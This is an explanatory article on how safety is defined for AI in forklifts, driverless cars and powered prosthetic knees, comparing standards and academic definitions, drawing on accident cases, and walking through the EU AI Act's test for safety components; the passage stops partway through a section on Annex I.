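# What safety means for AI in robots, vehicles and artificial limbs

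## What the definition says and the words it rests on

Under a widely used definition, an artificial intelligence (AI) system is safe when it functions properly internally and causes no unintended harm. The definition comes from *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 review by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center. Security is separate and concerns external threats, such as an attacker tampering with the system.

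By then governments, companies, professional bodies and campaign groups had published lists of principles for AI, and Fjeld's team wanted to see how far the lists agreed. They chose 36 documents deliberately rather than at random and coded the principles by hand. They found 47 principles and sorted them into eight themes. One theme, safety and security, appeared in 29 of the 36 documents (81%). Safety as a principle of its own appeared in 22 documents (61%) and security in 24 (67%), so at least 17 must have contained both.

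The percentages describe only the documents the team picked. The definition summarises what many authors seemed to mean. Nobody wrote it as a test that a machine could pass or fail, and it contains no measure of how much harm is too much. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a principle with nearly the same two parts. Under its *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, AI systems should "function appropriately" and pose no "unreasonable" safety or security risks, in normal use or foreseeable misuse. The word "unreasonable" is important there, and the Harvard wording has no similar qualifier. Competing definitions exist, and engineers disagree about where security begins, but most definitions use the same few words.

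### Three machines

Three example machines make the vocabulary easier to follow. The first is a camera-equipped warehouse forklift that brakes when somebody steps into its path. The second is a driverless car carrying passengers through a city. The third is a powered knee, a motorised joint in an artificial leg for someone who has lost a leg above the knee. It bends and stiffens in time with the wearer's stride.

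Robots, vehicles and artificial limbs have different buyers and regulators and move at very different speeds, but in all of them software acts directly on people's bodies. A chatbot's bad advice hurts nobody until someone acts on it, but a forklift whose software fails to detect a person keeps moving, and there may be no one in a position to stop it.

Lawmakers grouped machines like these together fairly early. The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (February 2017) covered autonomous vehicles, drones, care robots, medical robots and "human repair and enhancement", which included robotic prostheses. In a separate paragraph on robots at work, the Parliament wrote that they can take over dangerous tasks, but that more contact between people and robots also creates new risks. It proposed to define a smart robot partly by its having "at least a minor physical support", which excludes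 pure software. It also held designers responsible for products that are "safe, secure and fit for purpose". This wording is close to the later Harvard definition, but the resolution doesn't define any of the three terms.

RoboLaw, a research project with European Commission funding, had already grouped these technologies in its guidelines for European policymakers. The guidelines covered driverless vehicles, prostheses and exoskeletons, surgical robots and robot companions, as recorded in the *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the Commission's site for research results. The resolution followed this academic grouping and is an early example from a legislature. It dealt mainly with liability, meaning who pays after an accident. It asked the Commission to propose a law and set no safety requirements of its own.

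The RoboLaw researchers thought the machines they studied had little in common. Andrea Bertolini, a law professor on the project, explained in Robohub's *RoboLaw* (2014) that the team saw no point in looking for a trait shared by prostheses, driverless vehicles and robot vacuum cleaners, so they analysed each kind of device separately. His case is persuasive on liability. Compulsory insurance might work for driverless cars, which could have millions of owners, but fail for prostheses, where the market is small and insurers could not easily estimate the costs.

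The grouping makes more sense for safety, because an engineer has to ask the same questions about an artificial knee as about a car, even though the answers can differ a lot. In factories, trained people use robots in a controlled space, and safety depends mostly on whether the machine works, according to a summary published by CORDIS. In homes, hospitals and streets, robots meet people with no training, and safety depends on how the robots and people interact. The abstract of a more recent talk, Digital Futures' *Re-imagining safety engineering for embodied AI systems*, still groups robotaxis, smart medical devices and household robots as "embodied AI", meaning machine learning that interacts with the physical world.

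### Harm, hazard, risk and the other basic terms

Safety engineers defined most of their terms before machine-learned software arrived. The most general source for these terms is *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, published by the two main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC.

**Harm** is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A forklift causes harm if it crushes a foot or knocks a drum of solvent into a drain. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares the definitions in three vehicle standards. ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions in road vehicles, counts only physical injury to people as harm. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, uses the broader word "loss", which also covers property, the environment and animals. A driverless car that wrecks an empty parked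 van has therefore caused a loss under UL 4600 but no harm under ISO 26262. Some authors also count psychological and social damage as harm.

A **hazard** is a potential source of harm, whether or not the harm ever happens. For a machine, that usually means a condition it can get into, such as a forklift rolling toward a person its software has not detected.

**Risk** combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. ISO/IEC break likelihood down into how much people are exposed to the hazard, how often a dangerous event occurs, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. A forklift poses the same hazard in a fenced-off aisle as in one that pedestrians cross every minute, but the risk is higher in the second because people are more exposed. The chance of avoiding harm also varies between machines. A warehouse worker may have time to jump clear of a slow truck, but someone wearing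 a powered knee cannot step away from it.

The guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a particular context, based on the current values of society. Every product carries some risk, so ISO/IEC say that the many people who take "safe" to mean protected from every hazard misunderstand the word. They advise standards writers to avoid the adjective where they can, and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". Similarly, if "avoidance of unintended harms" in the Harvard definition meant no harm ever, no forklift would qualify, with or without AI. To use the phrase, someone must first decide how much risk is tolerable, and for whom.

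A **malfunction** occurs when a part or system departs from its specified behaviour. Suppose the sensor that measures the angle of the powered knee sticks at one reading, and the joint stays straight when it should bend. An engineer can establish that this is a malfunction by comparing what the sensor did with what its designers specified. That comparison requires a specification, which is hard to provide for learned software.

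**Operating conditions** are the places, speeds, weather and users a system is designed for. Car engineers call them the operational design domain. For one car, these might be city streets in daylight, below 50 kilometres an hour, without snow. A driverless car has no human driver to judge when fog has become too thick, so Koopman and Widen argue that its makers must also ensure that it stays within its limits and responds acceptably when it is suddenly outside them. Their example is a sudden downpour on a day with a sunny forecast, which a safety claim limited to the intended conditions would not cover.

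A **safe state** is a condition that a machine can enter after a fault and in which it endangers nobody. This is easy for the forklift, which can stand still with the power off, though someone should still check what happens to a raised load. The idea applies poorly to the other two machines. A robotaxi that stops in its lane because its software cannot resolve a situation avoids a crash but may block a fire engine. Emergency responders in San Francisco reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department later put the number at 74. Koopman and Widen note that nobody definitively showed that any of these incidents injured anyone, though the delays created risk.

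Pulling over can be worse than stopping in place. In another of their cases, a vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi, which braked hard but still struck the person. The robotaxi stopped, but its software then lost track of the pedestrian, and the car pulled toward the side of the road, dragging the person underneath. An artificial knee that loses power halfway down a flight of stairs may drop its wearer, so switching off cannot simply be the default.

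### Where a learned component sits

A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from training on data. In most of these machines it is one link in a chain, and the rest of the chain is ordinary engineering. In the forklift the chain runs like this:

1. A camera records an image of the aisle.
2. A trained model turns the image into an estimate, for instance that a person is three metres ahead.
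3. A controller, which can be ordinary written code, compares that distance with the truck's stopping distance and issues a command to brake.
4. The motor and brakes carry out the command, the truck slows, and the camera records a new image.

In a prosthetic knee, sensors measure angle and load, a trained model might estimate whether the wearer is walking or climbing stairs, and the controller sets the motor's force to match. A car goes through the same steps with more sensors and more to estimate.

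Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, write the loop as a single equation:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, g(h(xₜ, e)))

The state of the vehicle at time t is xₜ, which includes its position, its speed and the distance to the car in front, and e is the environment, such as light, rain or fog. The model h turns xₜ and e into an estimate, and the controller g turns the estimate into steering and braking. The physics that produces the next state is f. Safety means that the vehicle never enters a set of unsafe states. For lane keeping, a state is unsafe when the car's distance from the centre of the lane reaches half the lane's width.

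Only h is learned in their system. If h were perfect, or its error had known limits, engineers could use established mathematics to show that the car stays out of the unsafe set. The errors of the two image networks in the study, Yolo and LaneNet, have no known limits and depend on the environment in complicated ways. The estimates got worse in simulated rain and fog, and in one scene the software failed to detect a nearby vehicle.

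Written code differs from a trained model because somebody chose its rules. A programmer might write that the forklift must brake whenever a laser scanner reports an object within two metres, and a tester can then place objects at 1.9 and 2.1 metres to check that the code follows the rule. Nobody can write a similar rule for which patterns of pixels show a person, so developers collect labelled images and train the model until its outputs mostly match the labels. "Detect every person" is still a sensible requirement, but it is an incomplete specification because nobody can list every image that should count.

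ISO/PAS 8800, a document on AI in road vehicles, makes about the same distinction. It defines an AI model as something that produces predictions "without being completely defined by human knowledge". Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) quote this definition in *What's Really Different with AI?* and prefer it to the one in the EU's AI Act, which they think is broad enough to cover any sufficiently complex set of hand-written rules. They add that, in practice, a large model can have so many interacting parameters that no engineer can follow how it reaches an output, and that a slight change in the input can change the output a great deal.

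Gaps in the training data become gaps in the model's behaviour, often without anyone noticing. Koopman and Widen point out that if a training set contains too few people in yellow clothing, the model might not recognise a construction worker in yellow as a worker, or even as a person. No line of code would be wrong, because the model would be doing what its training produced. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) holds more generally that conventional functional safety standards, which deal with whether control and protection systems work correctly, have failed to address what is peculiar to machine-learned software.

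One response is to build a substitute for the missing specification. Miao and colleagues trained a second network to predict, from each estimate, the range of true states that could have produced it. While the car drives, their software passes the riskiest state in that range to the controller. For example, it might assume that the car ahead is as close as it plausibly could be. In 45 simulated driving scenarios where the original system had violated its safety requirement, the correction kept the car safe in 33, and the corrected runs took 2.8% longer on average. The researchers suggest that the other 12 failed because the predicted ranges did not always contain the true state. The second network is also learned from data, so it can be wrong for the same reasons as the model it corrects.

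Nolte and colleagues argue that much of the difficulty with driverless cars comes from the open road, where developers cannot foresee every situation, and that a car running entirely on hand-written rules would face it too. Other problems, such as whether the training data covers enough cases, arise only in learned models. A driverless car has both kinds of problem, while a forklift in a closed warehouse with trained staff has mostly the second.

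## Why correct functioning and avoiding harm are two separate tests

The Harvard definition requires that a system function properly and that it cause no unintended harm. If either condition guaranteed the other, the definition would need only one. A quick way to check is to sort a few machines by which of the conditions they meet.

| | No harm | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Works as specified** | The forklift's camera picks up a pedestrian, and the truck stops short of her. | The forklift stops short of a pedestrian, exactly as specified, but the sudden braking throws a crate off the forks and onto her. |
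| **Departs from its specification** | The motor in a powered knee cuts out while the wearer is sitting at a desk. | A robotaxi fails to give way to a fire engine with its siren on, and the crash injures a passenger. |

The fire engine collision is a real case from Koopman and Widen's list of robotaxi incidents. The robotaxi had a green light, but the rules of the road required it to yield. The other three cases are invented but plausible.

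Correct functioning does not guarantee safety, as the forklift in the top right cell shows. An inspector could test its brakes all day and find nothing wrong, because the specification covered stopping distance but not loose loads. The absence of harm does not prove correct functioning either, because the dead motor in the bottom left cell is a malfunction even when its wearer is sitting down.

In the bottom left cell, either good design or luck prevented harm. Some trucks are designed with brakes that electric power holds open, so a power failure clamps them shut. Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) illustrates luck with the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*. One of its sister ships once sailed from Dover to Zeebrugge with the bow doors open and arrived without incident. A few years later the *Herald* left Zeebrugge with its own doors open, water flooded the car deck,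 and 193 people died.

Leveson also describes a DC-10 airliner that lost a cargo door over Windsor, Ontario, in June 1972. Part of the cabin floor collapsed and damaged the control cables. The pilot landed safely because he had taught himself to fly the plane using only the engines. The manufacturer blamed a baggage handler and looked for a way to stop handlers forcing the door. In March 1974 a cargo door opened on another DC-10, a full one, near Paris. Its floor also collapsed, and 346 people died.

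Which row a case belongs in depends on the specification. Suppose the forklift hits a worker who was crouching behind a pallet. If the specification required the truck to detect every person, this was a malfunction. If it required the truck to detect 99% of the people in a set of test images, missing one worker is within specification. The worker's injuries are the same in both cases. Learned components often make it unclear whether such an accident was a malfunction.

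### Reliable parts in an unsafe machine

Leveson, an MIT engineer who has studied software and accidents for some four decades, holds that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". By reliability she means the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, which are unplanned and unacceptable losses. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes have not failed, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance.

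In a column for *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, she compares firing a gun in an empty desert with firing it in a crowded shopping mall. The gun is equally reliable in both places, but firing it is safe only in the desert.

One of her cases is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA launched in January 1999 and lost as it tried to land. Leveson, in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, describes the design. The lander had three folding legs, each with a magnetic sensor that produced a voltage when the leg touched the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over, so the software was supposed to cut them as soon as it registered contact. The likely sequence was this:

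1. During the descent the legs unfolded, and the sensors gave a brief false signal. Engineers knew that the sensors did this.
2. The software accepted the false signal as a touchdown. According to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, a signal only had to last for two consecutive readings to count.
3. At an altitude of 40 metres the software began to act on the sensor data, and it shut down the engines.
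4. The lander fell and hit the surface at 22 metres per second, or about 80 kilometres an hour.

The sensors behaved as usual, and the software followed its requirements, which did not mention the false signals. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) reports that the test plans did not require anyone to check for them either. Engineers also failed to repeat a full test of the legs after correcting some wiring.

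No flight data confirm the sequence, and the investigators could not rule out other causes. Leveson also mentions that the software was required to protect against a premature touchdown signal. A reader could reasonably call the shutdown a malfunction under that general requirement, though not under the detailed requirements alone. Her argument still holds, because testing each part against its own detailed requirements would have missed the problem.

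Backups do not necessarily help. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up and exploded in June 1996, about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. Its guidance software came from the Ariane 4, where it had caused no trouble. The engineers had planned for random hardware faults, so they programmed each guidance computer to shut down after an error and let the other take over. Both computers received the same unexpected value, and both shut down as designed. Similarly, a second camera on the forklift would help if the first one broke, but probably not if both used the same trained model and that model had never learned to recognise a crouching worker.

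Both parts and whole systems can be reliable, but a part cannot be safe by itself. Leveson's example of a reliable system is a chemical plant that dependably makes its product while polluting the area around it. The company that sells a person detector can vouch for its error rate on a stated set of images, but not for the safety of the forklift that uses it, because the danger also depends on the truck's weight, speed and brakes, and on who walks through the aisles.

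The two goals sometimes conflict. A forklift that stops whenever its camera image is unclear will hit fewer people but also move fewer pallets. A manager who measures only how dependably it delivers pallets will want to make it stop less often.

Leveson writes that among hundreds of software-related accidents she has never seen one caused by faulty implementation of "correct, complete, and safe requirements". This claim deserves some caution because the word "complete" makes it hard to disprove. After almost any accident, somebody can name a missing requirement. The claim is also of limited use for a trained detector, because nobody can complete its requirements in advance.

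### How other definitions sort the same cases

Many competing definitions require only avoiding harm, not correct functioning. ISO/IEC's test is whether the risk is tolerable. The first edition of their guide worded this as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm", and they treat "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms. They reconfirmed the current edition in July 2025. Their definition covers both rows of the table because it depends on how great the risk was, not on whether anything malfunctioned. *Safety Engineering*, course notes from Fort Hays State University based on Ian Sommerville's textbook, explicitly states that a safe system operates without danger "normally or abnormally".

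Judging safety by risk also changes how the columns work. The DC-10 over Windsor was unsafe even though everyone survived, because the same fault could easily have killed them. A forklift whose risk is tolerable may still injure someone, and the injury alone does not prove that the forklift was unsafe. Read literally, a definition that requires no unintended harm would wrongly class that forklift as unsafe if it injured someone, and on its own would also class the DC-10 as safe.

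For carmakers, ISO 26262, the standard on malfunctions in road vehicles, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning risk judged unacceptable under "valid societal moral concepts". This is narrower than the ISO/IEC definition because the standard covers only hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour. The scope statement in ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the standard's vocabulary volume, sets the same limit and also excludes systems unique to special vehicles, such as systems for drivers with disabilities.

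The ISO 26262 definition therefore leaves out the top row of the table. Koopman and Widen point out that the standard rests on an implicit assumption that a system is safe if it perfectly carries out its design intent. The forklift that drops its crate shows why that can be false. The restriction is sensible in a standard about malfunctions, and a companion standard, ISO 21448, covers harm that occurs without a malfunction. It becomes a problem when someone quotes the ISO 26262 definition as if it covered everything that could go wrong with a car.

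Habli (2024), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, returns to the older and broader wording. Ibrahim Habli, a safety researcher at the University of York, defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI", and then explains the definition a term at a time:

- **Use** means the software in its setting, which includes other software, the hardware, the physical surroundings, the people, and social pressures such as staff shortages. A forklift that is safe with a supervisor on the floor may not be safe after the warehouse cuts the supervisor's job.
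- **Causation** can be direct, as when a trained model steers a car, or indirect, as when a doctor acts on a program's advice. It can also start much earlier, with the people who collected the training data.
- **Harm** traditionally meant physical damage. Habli adds psychological harm, discrimination, loss of privacy, misinformation and threats to democratic institutions.
- **Risk** has its usual meaning, but Habli doesn't think of it as a fact waiting for someone to calculate it. The estimate depends on things that are hard to quantify, such as how people will really use the machine.
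- **Acceptability** depends on who bears the risk and what they get in return.

He adds that freedom from unacceptable risk is almost never certain, so developers should say how confident they are and why. He recommends a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence.

Habli's definition classifies the four cells much as the ISO/IEC definition does, but it covers more kinds of harm. It also makes safety depend on the setting, so a developer cannot establish it by testing a model in isolation.

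In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) ask which research should be called "AI safety". They count any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or deployment of AI. They defend this definition against two narrower views they find among researchers, that the field is about catastrophes from future systems and that it is a branch of safety engineering.

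They argue that a narrower field would separate problems that have the same cause. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what its training text contained, so it makes little sense to assign the two problems to different disciplines. A field limited to engineering would also exclude experts who know how to prevent harm by other means, such as regulation.

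They also argue that the broad definition would reduce harm the most. They imagine a research community that chooses projects purely by how much harm each is expected to prevent, and compare it with communities that restrict themselves to catastrophes or to engineering methods. This setup almost guarantees that the unrestricted community does best. Real funders might not choose projects this well even if they adopted the broader definition.

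Under this definition, work on the forklift's crate and on the robotaxi's failure to yield both count as AI safety. Repairing a harmless malfunction also counts if the aim is to prevent later harm. But the definition sets no limit on risk, so no machine can pass or fail it, and it is more useful for deciding whom to consult than for deciding whether to switch a machine on.

The definitions differ most in the harms they count:

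| Definition | Psychological harm | Discrimination | A surgeon's cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard review | Not specified | Not specified | Excluded, because it is intended |
| ISO/IEC | Counts if it damages health | Counts only if it leads to injury or damage | Counts as harm, but the risk may be tolerable |
| ISO 26262 | Unclear | Excluded | Does not arise in cars |
| Habli | Counts | Counts | Counts as harm, but may be justified |
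| Harding and Kirk-Giannini | Counts | Counts | Not discussed |

ISO 26262 defines harm as "physical injury or damage to the health of persons", according to *ISO 26262 용어*, a Korean page of the standard's terms. The wording is unclear because "physical" could apply to the whole phrase or only to "injury".

Habli gives the example of a surgeon's incision, which injures the patient on purpose but which the expected benefit can justify. If safety covered only unintended harm, a surgical robot's precise, intended but unnecessary cut would not count as a safety failure. Habli's definition counts the cut as harm, and safety then depends on whether the risk was acceptable.

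When machines move, discrimination often puts people in physical danger. A forklift might detect people in wheelchairs less reliably than people on foot. Their injuries would count under any definition based on injuries, but an average over all pedestrians could still look fine. Asking who bears the risk, as Habli does, would reveal the problem. Koopman and Widen would go further and include limits on such patterns in the definition of safety for vehicles. Some discrimination injures nobody. If a care robot understood some accents poorly, people with those accents would get less help, but the ISO/IEC definition would not cover this unless their health suffered.

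### Objections to the wording

Somebody has to choose the limit beyond which a risk is "unacceptable". The ISO/IEC guide lets that limit depend on society's values, what is achievable, what the product has to do, and factors such as cost-effectiveness. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, borrow the physicist Alvin Weinberg's term "trans-scientific" for such questions, because engineers can supply information but the answer is partly moral and political.

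Whether a system counts as safe also depends on the standard of comparison chosen. *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, by Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond, which came out of a January 2023 workshop, lists several possible meanings of "safe". A safe system might do no harm, do more good than harm, do less harm than whatever it replaces, or merely have the potential to do less harm in future. A driverless car that killed fewer people than human drivers do would be safe compared with what it replaces, but not by the standard of doing no harm.

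If the word "unacceptable" were removed, somebody would still decide which harms to ignore, but less openly. Habli proposes involving the people affected, or representatives they trust, such as regulators. The ISO/IEC procedure has a gap here because either a standards committee or the manufacturer may assess the risk, and neither has to include the warehouse workers whom the truck might hit.

"Functions as intended" has a similar problem, because people can intend different things. US regulators had one driving system recalled because its maker had programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour. The cars did what their maker intended, but rolling through the signs was illegal. With an artificial limb, the wearer's intention also matters.

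Habli describes an earlier gap between what people want from an AI system and the specification that developers work from. A test of correct functioning compares the machine with the specification, so it cannot show that the specification was wrong. The best reply to this problem is to say whose intention counts and which document records it. ISO/IEC define intended use through the information that comes with the product, which gives priority to the supplier. They limit the supplier's control by adding reasonably foreseeable misuse, including the predictable behaviour of children, older people and people with disabilities.

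*Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, by Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, covers only failures of design, specification or behaviour. It excludes malicious or careless use of a system that works correctly. Malicious use raises separate questions that belong to security, but excluding careless use is harder to defend for a physical machine. If a forklift keeps stopping for no reason, its designers should expect someone to eventually tape over the sensor.

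A very broad notion of harm raises the opposite worry, that engineers will have nothing definite to test. A team can measure how often a forklift fails to detect a crouching worker, but it can't measure on a test track whether the truck threatens democratic institutions. Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider a related complaint, that their definition is so broad that it is trivial. They reply that it still excludes, for example, work on whether an AI system's power is legitimate, on justice for people it has already harmed, or on using AI to help people flourish. That answers the charge of triviality, but it doesn't help the forklift team decide what to test.

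Habli's reply is more practical. He wants AI safety to be "expansive and specific", considering many kinds of harm and using the established methods of safety engineering to control the physical and psychological ones. He doesn't explain how to test for discrimination or loss of privacy. Einarsson and colleagues suggest sorting harms by who suffers them (individuals, groups or society), recording which kinds of system tend to cause which harms, and estimating how bad each harm is from its severity and the scale of use. They leave the details of that estimate to later discussion. They also think that harms to society come more often from systems that work correctly than from errors in the code, so leaving those harms out would, by definition, remove many of the cases in the top right cell.

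### Choosing a definition for a particular machine

A workable rule is to start with "freedom from unacceptable risk of unintended harm" and make each part of it concrete:

1. Describe the use, including where the machine will work, who will be near it, and what misuse people can foresee.
2. List the harms. Injury, damage to health, and damage to property or the environment always go on the list. Add a wider harm, such as discrimination, if the machine could cause it in that use and somebody can say how they would notice it. If a serious harm fails the second condition, record it and name someone to deal with it by other means.
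3. If the machine hurts people on purpose for their own benefit, put that harm on the list too, and say who decides whether it is justified.
4. Record who set the limit on risk and who will bear the risk.
5. Make correct functioning a separate requirement, and name the document that defines it.

The next step is to check the result against the four cells. It is too narrow if the forklift that threw its crate or the ferry that arrived with its doors open would pass.

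For the forklift, the list would include injuries to anyone in the aisles, damage to stock and shelving, and worse detection of some people than others. It would leave out misinformation, because a forklift can't spread it. For the powered knee, falls would come first, but the list might also include a fear of falling strong enough to keep the wearer at home. A clinician could ask about that fear at each visit.

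## Deciding whether an AI part counts as a safety component

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, defines which AI parts count as "safety components". A company that sells machines in the EU has to use this definition, even if it defines safety differently itself. A part that meets the definition may be classed as "high-risk", the category that carries most of the Act's duties. In July 2026 lawmakers changed the definition and moved machinery, which includes forklifts and industrial robots, to a different set of rules, so guides to the Act from before that date are wrong on both points.

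### What follows from the label

Article 6(1) of the Act sets two conditions for AI in products. The AI system must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or be such a product itself. The product must also require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent organisation called a notified body checks before sale that the product meets its legal requirements.

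A safety component is therefore not always high-risk. Manufacturers of simple, low-risk products can usually do the check themselves, and the AI in those products is then not classed as high-risk.

A high-risk product can also meet the third-party condition without a notified body ever having examined it. Some product laws let a manufacturer check its own product if it follows harmonised standards, which are technical standards that the EU recognises as a way to comply. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat such products as meeting the condition anyway, because the law still subjects them to extra scrutiny. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, lets manufacturers keep the option to check their own products.

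The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, must manage its risks, meet quality criteria for the training data, keep technical documents and logs, and make human oversight possible. The provider must also monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents. The training data rules matter most for a learned detector like the forklift's. For AI in products, these duties begin on 2 August 2028.

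### The old and new definitions

Under the 2024 definition, a part of a product or AI system was a safety component if it fulfilled "a safety function", or if its failure or malfunctioning "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". Regulation 2026/1744, dated 8 July 2026 and in force since 27 July, kept both criteria and added some detail.

| | AI Act of 2024 | Since 27 July 2026 |
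|---|---|---|
| **Safety function** | Counts, but the Act does not define it | Counts where the part's "intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks" to people's health and safety or to property |
| **Dangerous failure** | Counts if it endangers people or property | Unchanged |
| **Efficiency, convenience and similar uses** | No special rule | Excluded by Article 6(1a), unless failure would endanger health and safety (Article 6(1b)) |
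| **Products that need third-party assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety** | No special rule | Do not meet the third-party condition (Article 6(1c)) |

Lawmakers gave their reasons in recital 7, saying that the old definition was unclear and risked making too many systems high-risk. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles but not to override them.

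The change is smaller than it looks. Although the Commission based its draft guidelines of 19 May 2026 on the 2024 wording, they already define a safety function by the purpose the provider gives the system. Commission officials may have anticipated the change, since negotiators had reached a provisional deal on 7 May, according to Hannover Messe's *EU Relaxes Key AI Requirements for the Mechanical Engineering Industry* (2026). The change also leaves unchanged the alternative based on dangerous failure, which covers most of the parts that could hurt somebody.

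### The test in order

1. **Find the intended purpose.** The evidence is the provider's instructions, technical documents and sales material. If the purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, the part is a safety component.
2. **If the purpose is something else, work out what would happen if the part failed or malfunctioned.** It is a safety component if that would endanger people or property. The Commission's draft leaves out purely theoretical dangers, financial loss and inconvenience. For example, software that tunes a gas boiler for efficiency counts if its failure could produce carbon monoxide, but software that only schedules the heating does not.
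3. **Check the exclusion in Article 6(1a).** A part does not count if its sole use is for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.
4. **Check the override in Article 6(1b).** Whatever the result of the previous step, the part does count if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.
5. **Check why the product needs a third-party assessment.** If the only reason is something like radio interference that does not affect health and safety, Article 6(1c) applies and the AI is not high-risk by this route.

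Articles 6(1a) and 6(1b) nearly cancel each other out. A convenience feature that has no safety purpose and cannot fail dangerously was already outside the definition of a safety component, and one whose failure could injure somebody still counts as a safety component under the override.

The exclusions in Article 6(1a) seem to change the result only when the danger is to property alone, because the definition of a safety component mentions property and the override in Article 6(1b) does not. For example, software that stacks pallets at night in an empty warehouse might bring down a row of shelving if it failed. Its failure endangers property, so it meets the definition. But if it exists solely for efficiency, Article 6(1a) arguably excludes it, and Article 6(1b) does not reverse that. The text equally supports the opposite reading, that software able to bring down shelving is not limited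 to "non-safety" aspects.

### Four parts

| Part | Purpose | If it fails | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forklift emergency braking | Avoid hitting people | The truck hits someone | Yes, because of its purpose |
| Route optimiser for a forklift fleet | Shorten trips | Pallets arrive late | No, if braking and speed limits work independently |
| Camera that checks printed labels | Quality control | Boxes leave with the wrong label | Usually no |
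| Powered-knee controller | Help the wearer walk | The wearer falls | Yes, because of the consequences |

The forklift is the easiest case because it closely resembles one of the Commission's examples, a vision system that detects a person in a robot's work area and stops the robot.

Whether the route optimiser is a safety component depends on what else it controls. If it also sets the trucks' speed, or decides when they may enter an aisle that pedestrians use, a failure could injure someone. The Commission gives a similar example from farming. A system that aims a crop sprayer may exist only to save chemicals, but it can still be a safety component if it does not adequately account for people nearby. An optimiser can also be high-risk under the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, which includes allocating tasks to workers based on their behaviour or personal traits.

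Whether the camera counts as a safety component depends on what it inspects. A camera that checks a truck's forks for cracks before each shift would have a safety function, since the Commission's draft includes detecting worn parts whose failure may cause harm among such functions. A factory camera that inspects new brake discs is harder to classify. It is part of the inspection line, not the vehicle that gets the disc, and under the draft, danger is assessed "in the product context". On that reading, the camera may not be a safety component, even though a missed crack could kill a driver.

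The maker of a prosthetic knee would probably describe its controller as a way to walk more naturally, which sounds like "user assistance". That description doesn't matter under the override, because the wearer can fall if the controller fails on the stairs. If the maker advertises that the knee helps people recover from a stumble, the controller also has a safety purpose.

The software that drives a robotaxi is a safety component too. The Commission's draft treats lane assistance the same way, even when a carmaker sells it as a comfort feature, because unexpected steering could cause a crash.

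### How much the provider decides

Under recital 7, the provider determines the intended purpose. A forklift maker could therefore market its camera-based braking as a way to protect the load from sudden stops, and write in the manual that the driver remains responsible for avoiding people. Article 6(1b) is meant to cover such cases because it depends on consequences. A table in the Commission's draft rates the provider's control over the result as "high" when the test is based on purpose and "lower" when it is based on consequences. The evidence also changes, from manuals and brochures to the system's design and an analysis of how it can fail.

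In principle this closes the loophole, but the provider usually writes the failure analysis as well, and an authority may not read it until after an accident. The maker might also argue that a failure is harmless because the driver can brake.

Ståhl and Romani (2026) give an invented example in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, written for the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). A forklift's AI fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind some boxes, and the driver brakes just in time. The Commission's draft defines endangerment as an increase in hazard and includes a failure that "prevents a protective response", so a failure can count even if nobody is hit. A maker would therefore have a poor argument if it cited the driver's braking as proof that the failure endangered nobody.

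### Whether a missed detection is a failure

The test relies on the words "failure or malfunctioning", which fit learned software badly because a camera that misses the crouching worker may still be within its specification. The European Commission's draft guidelines take a broader view, under which the words may cover missed detections (false negatives), false alarms, slow responses and performance that drifts over time. On this reading, a missed worker is a failure whatever error rate the specification allowed. But the general part of the guidelines, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), states that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

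Some AI parts count as safety components however "failure" is defined. A forklift's braking system qualifies because of its purpose. A prosthetic knee's controller qualifies because one dangerous kind of failure is enough, and everybody would call a software crash on the stairs a failure.

The meaning of "failure" matters for a part that has no safety purpose and is dangerous only when it gives a bad answer. Suppose the route optimiser learned from data recorded during quiet hours, and it sends trucks down an aisle that fills with people at shift change. The program has not crashed or broken any rule in its specification. The optimiser is not a safety component if "failure" means a departure from the specification, but it probably is one if "failure" includes wrong outputs, as the Commission thinks. The Commission's reading seems better, since otherwise a provider could keep a dangerous part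 out of the category by writing a weaker specification.

### Which law governs each machine

Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. The high-risk requirements apply directly to AI in products covered by the laws in Section A. Almost none of them apply to products covered by Section B, and the EU is supposed to write similar requirements into those laws instead.

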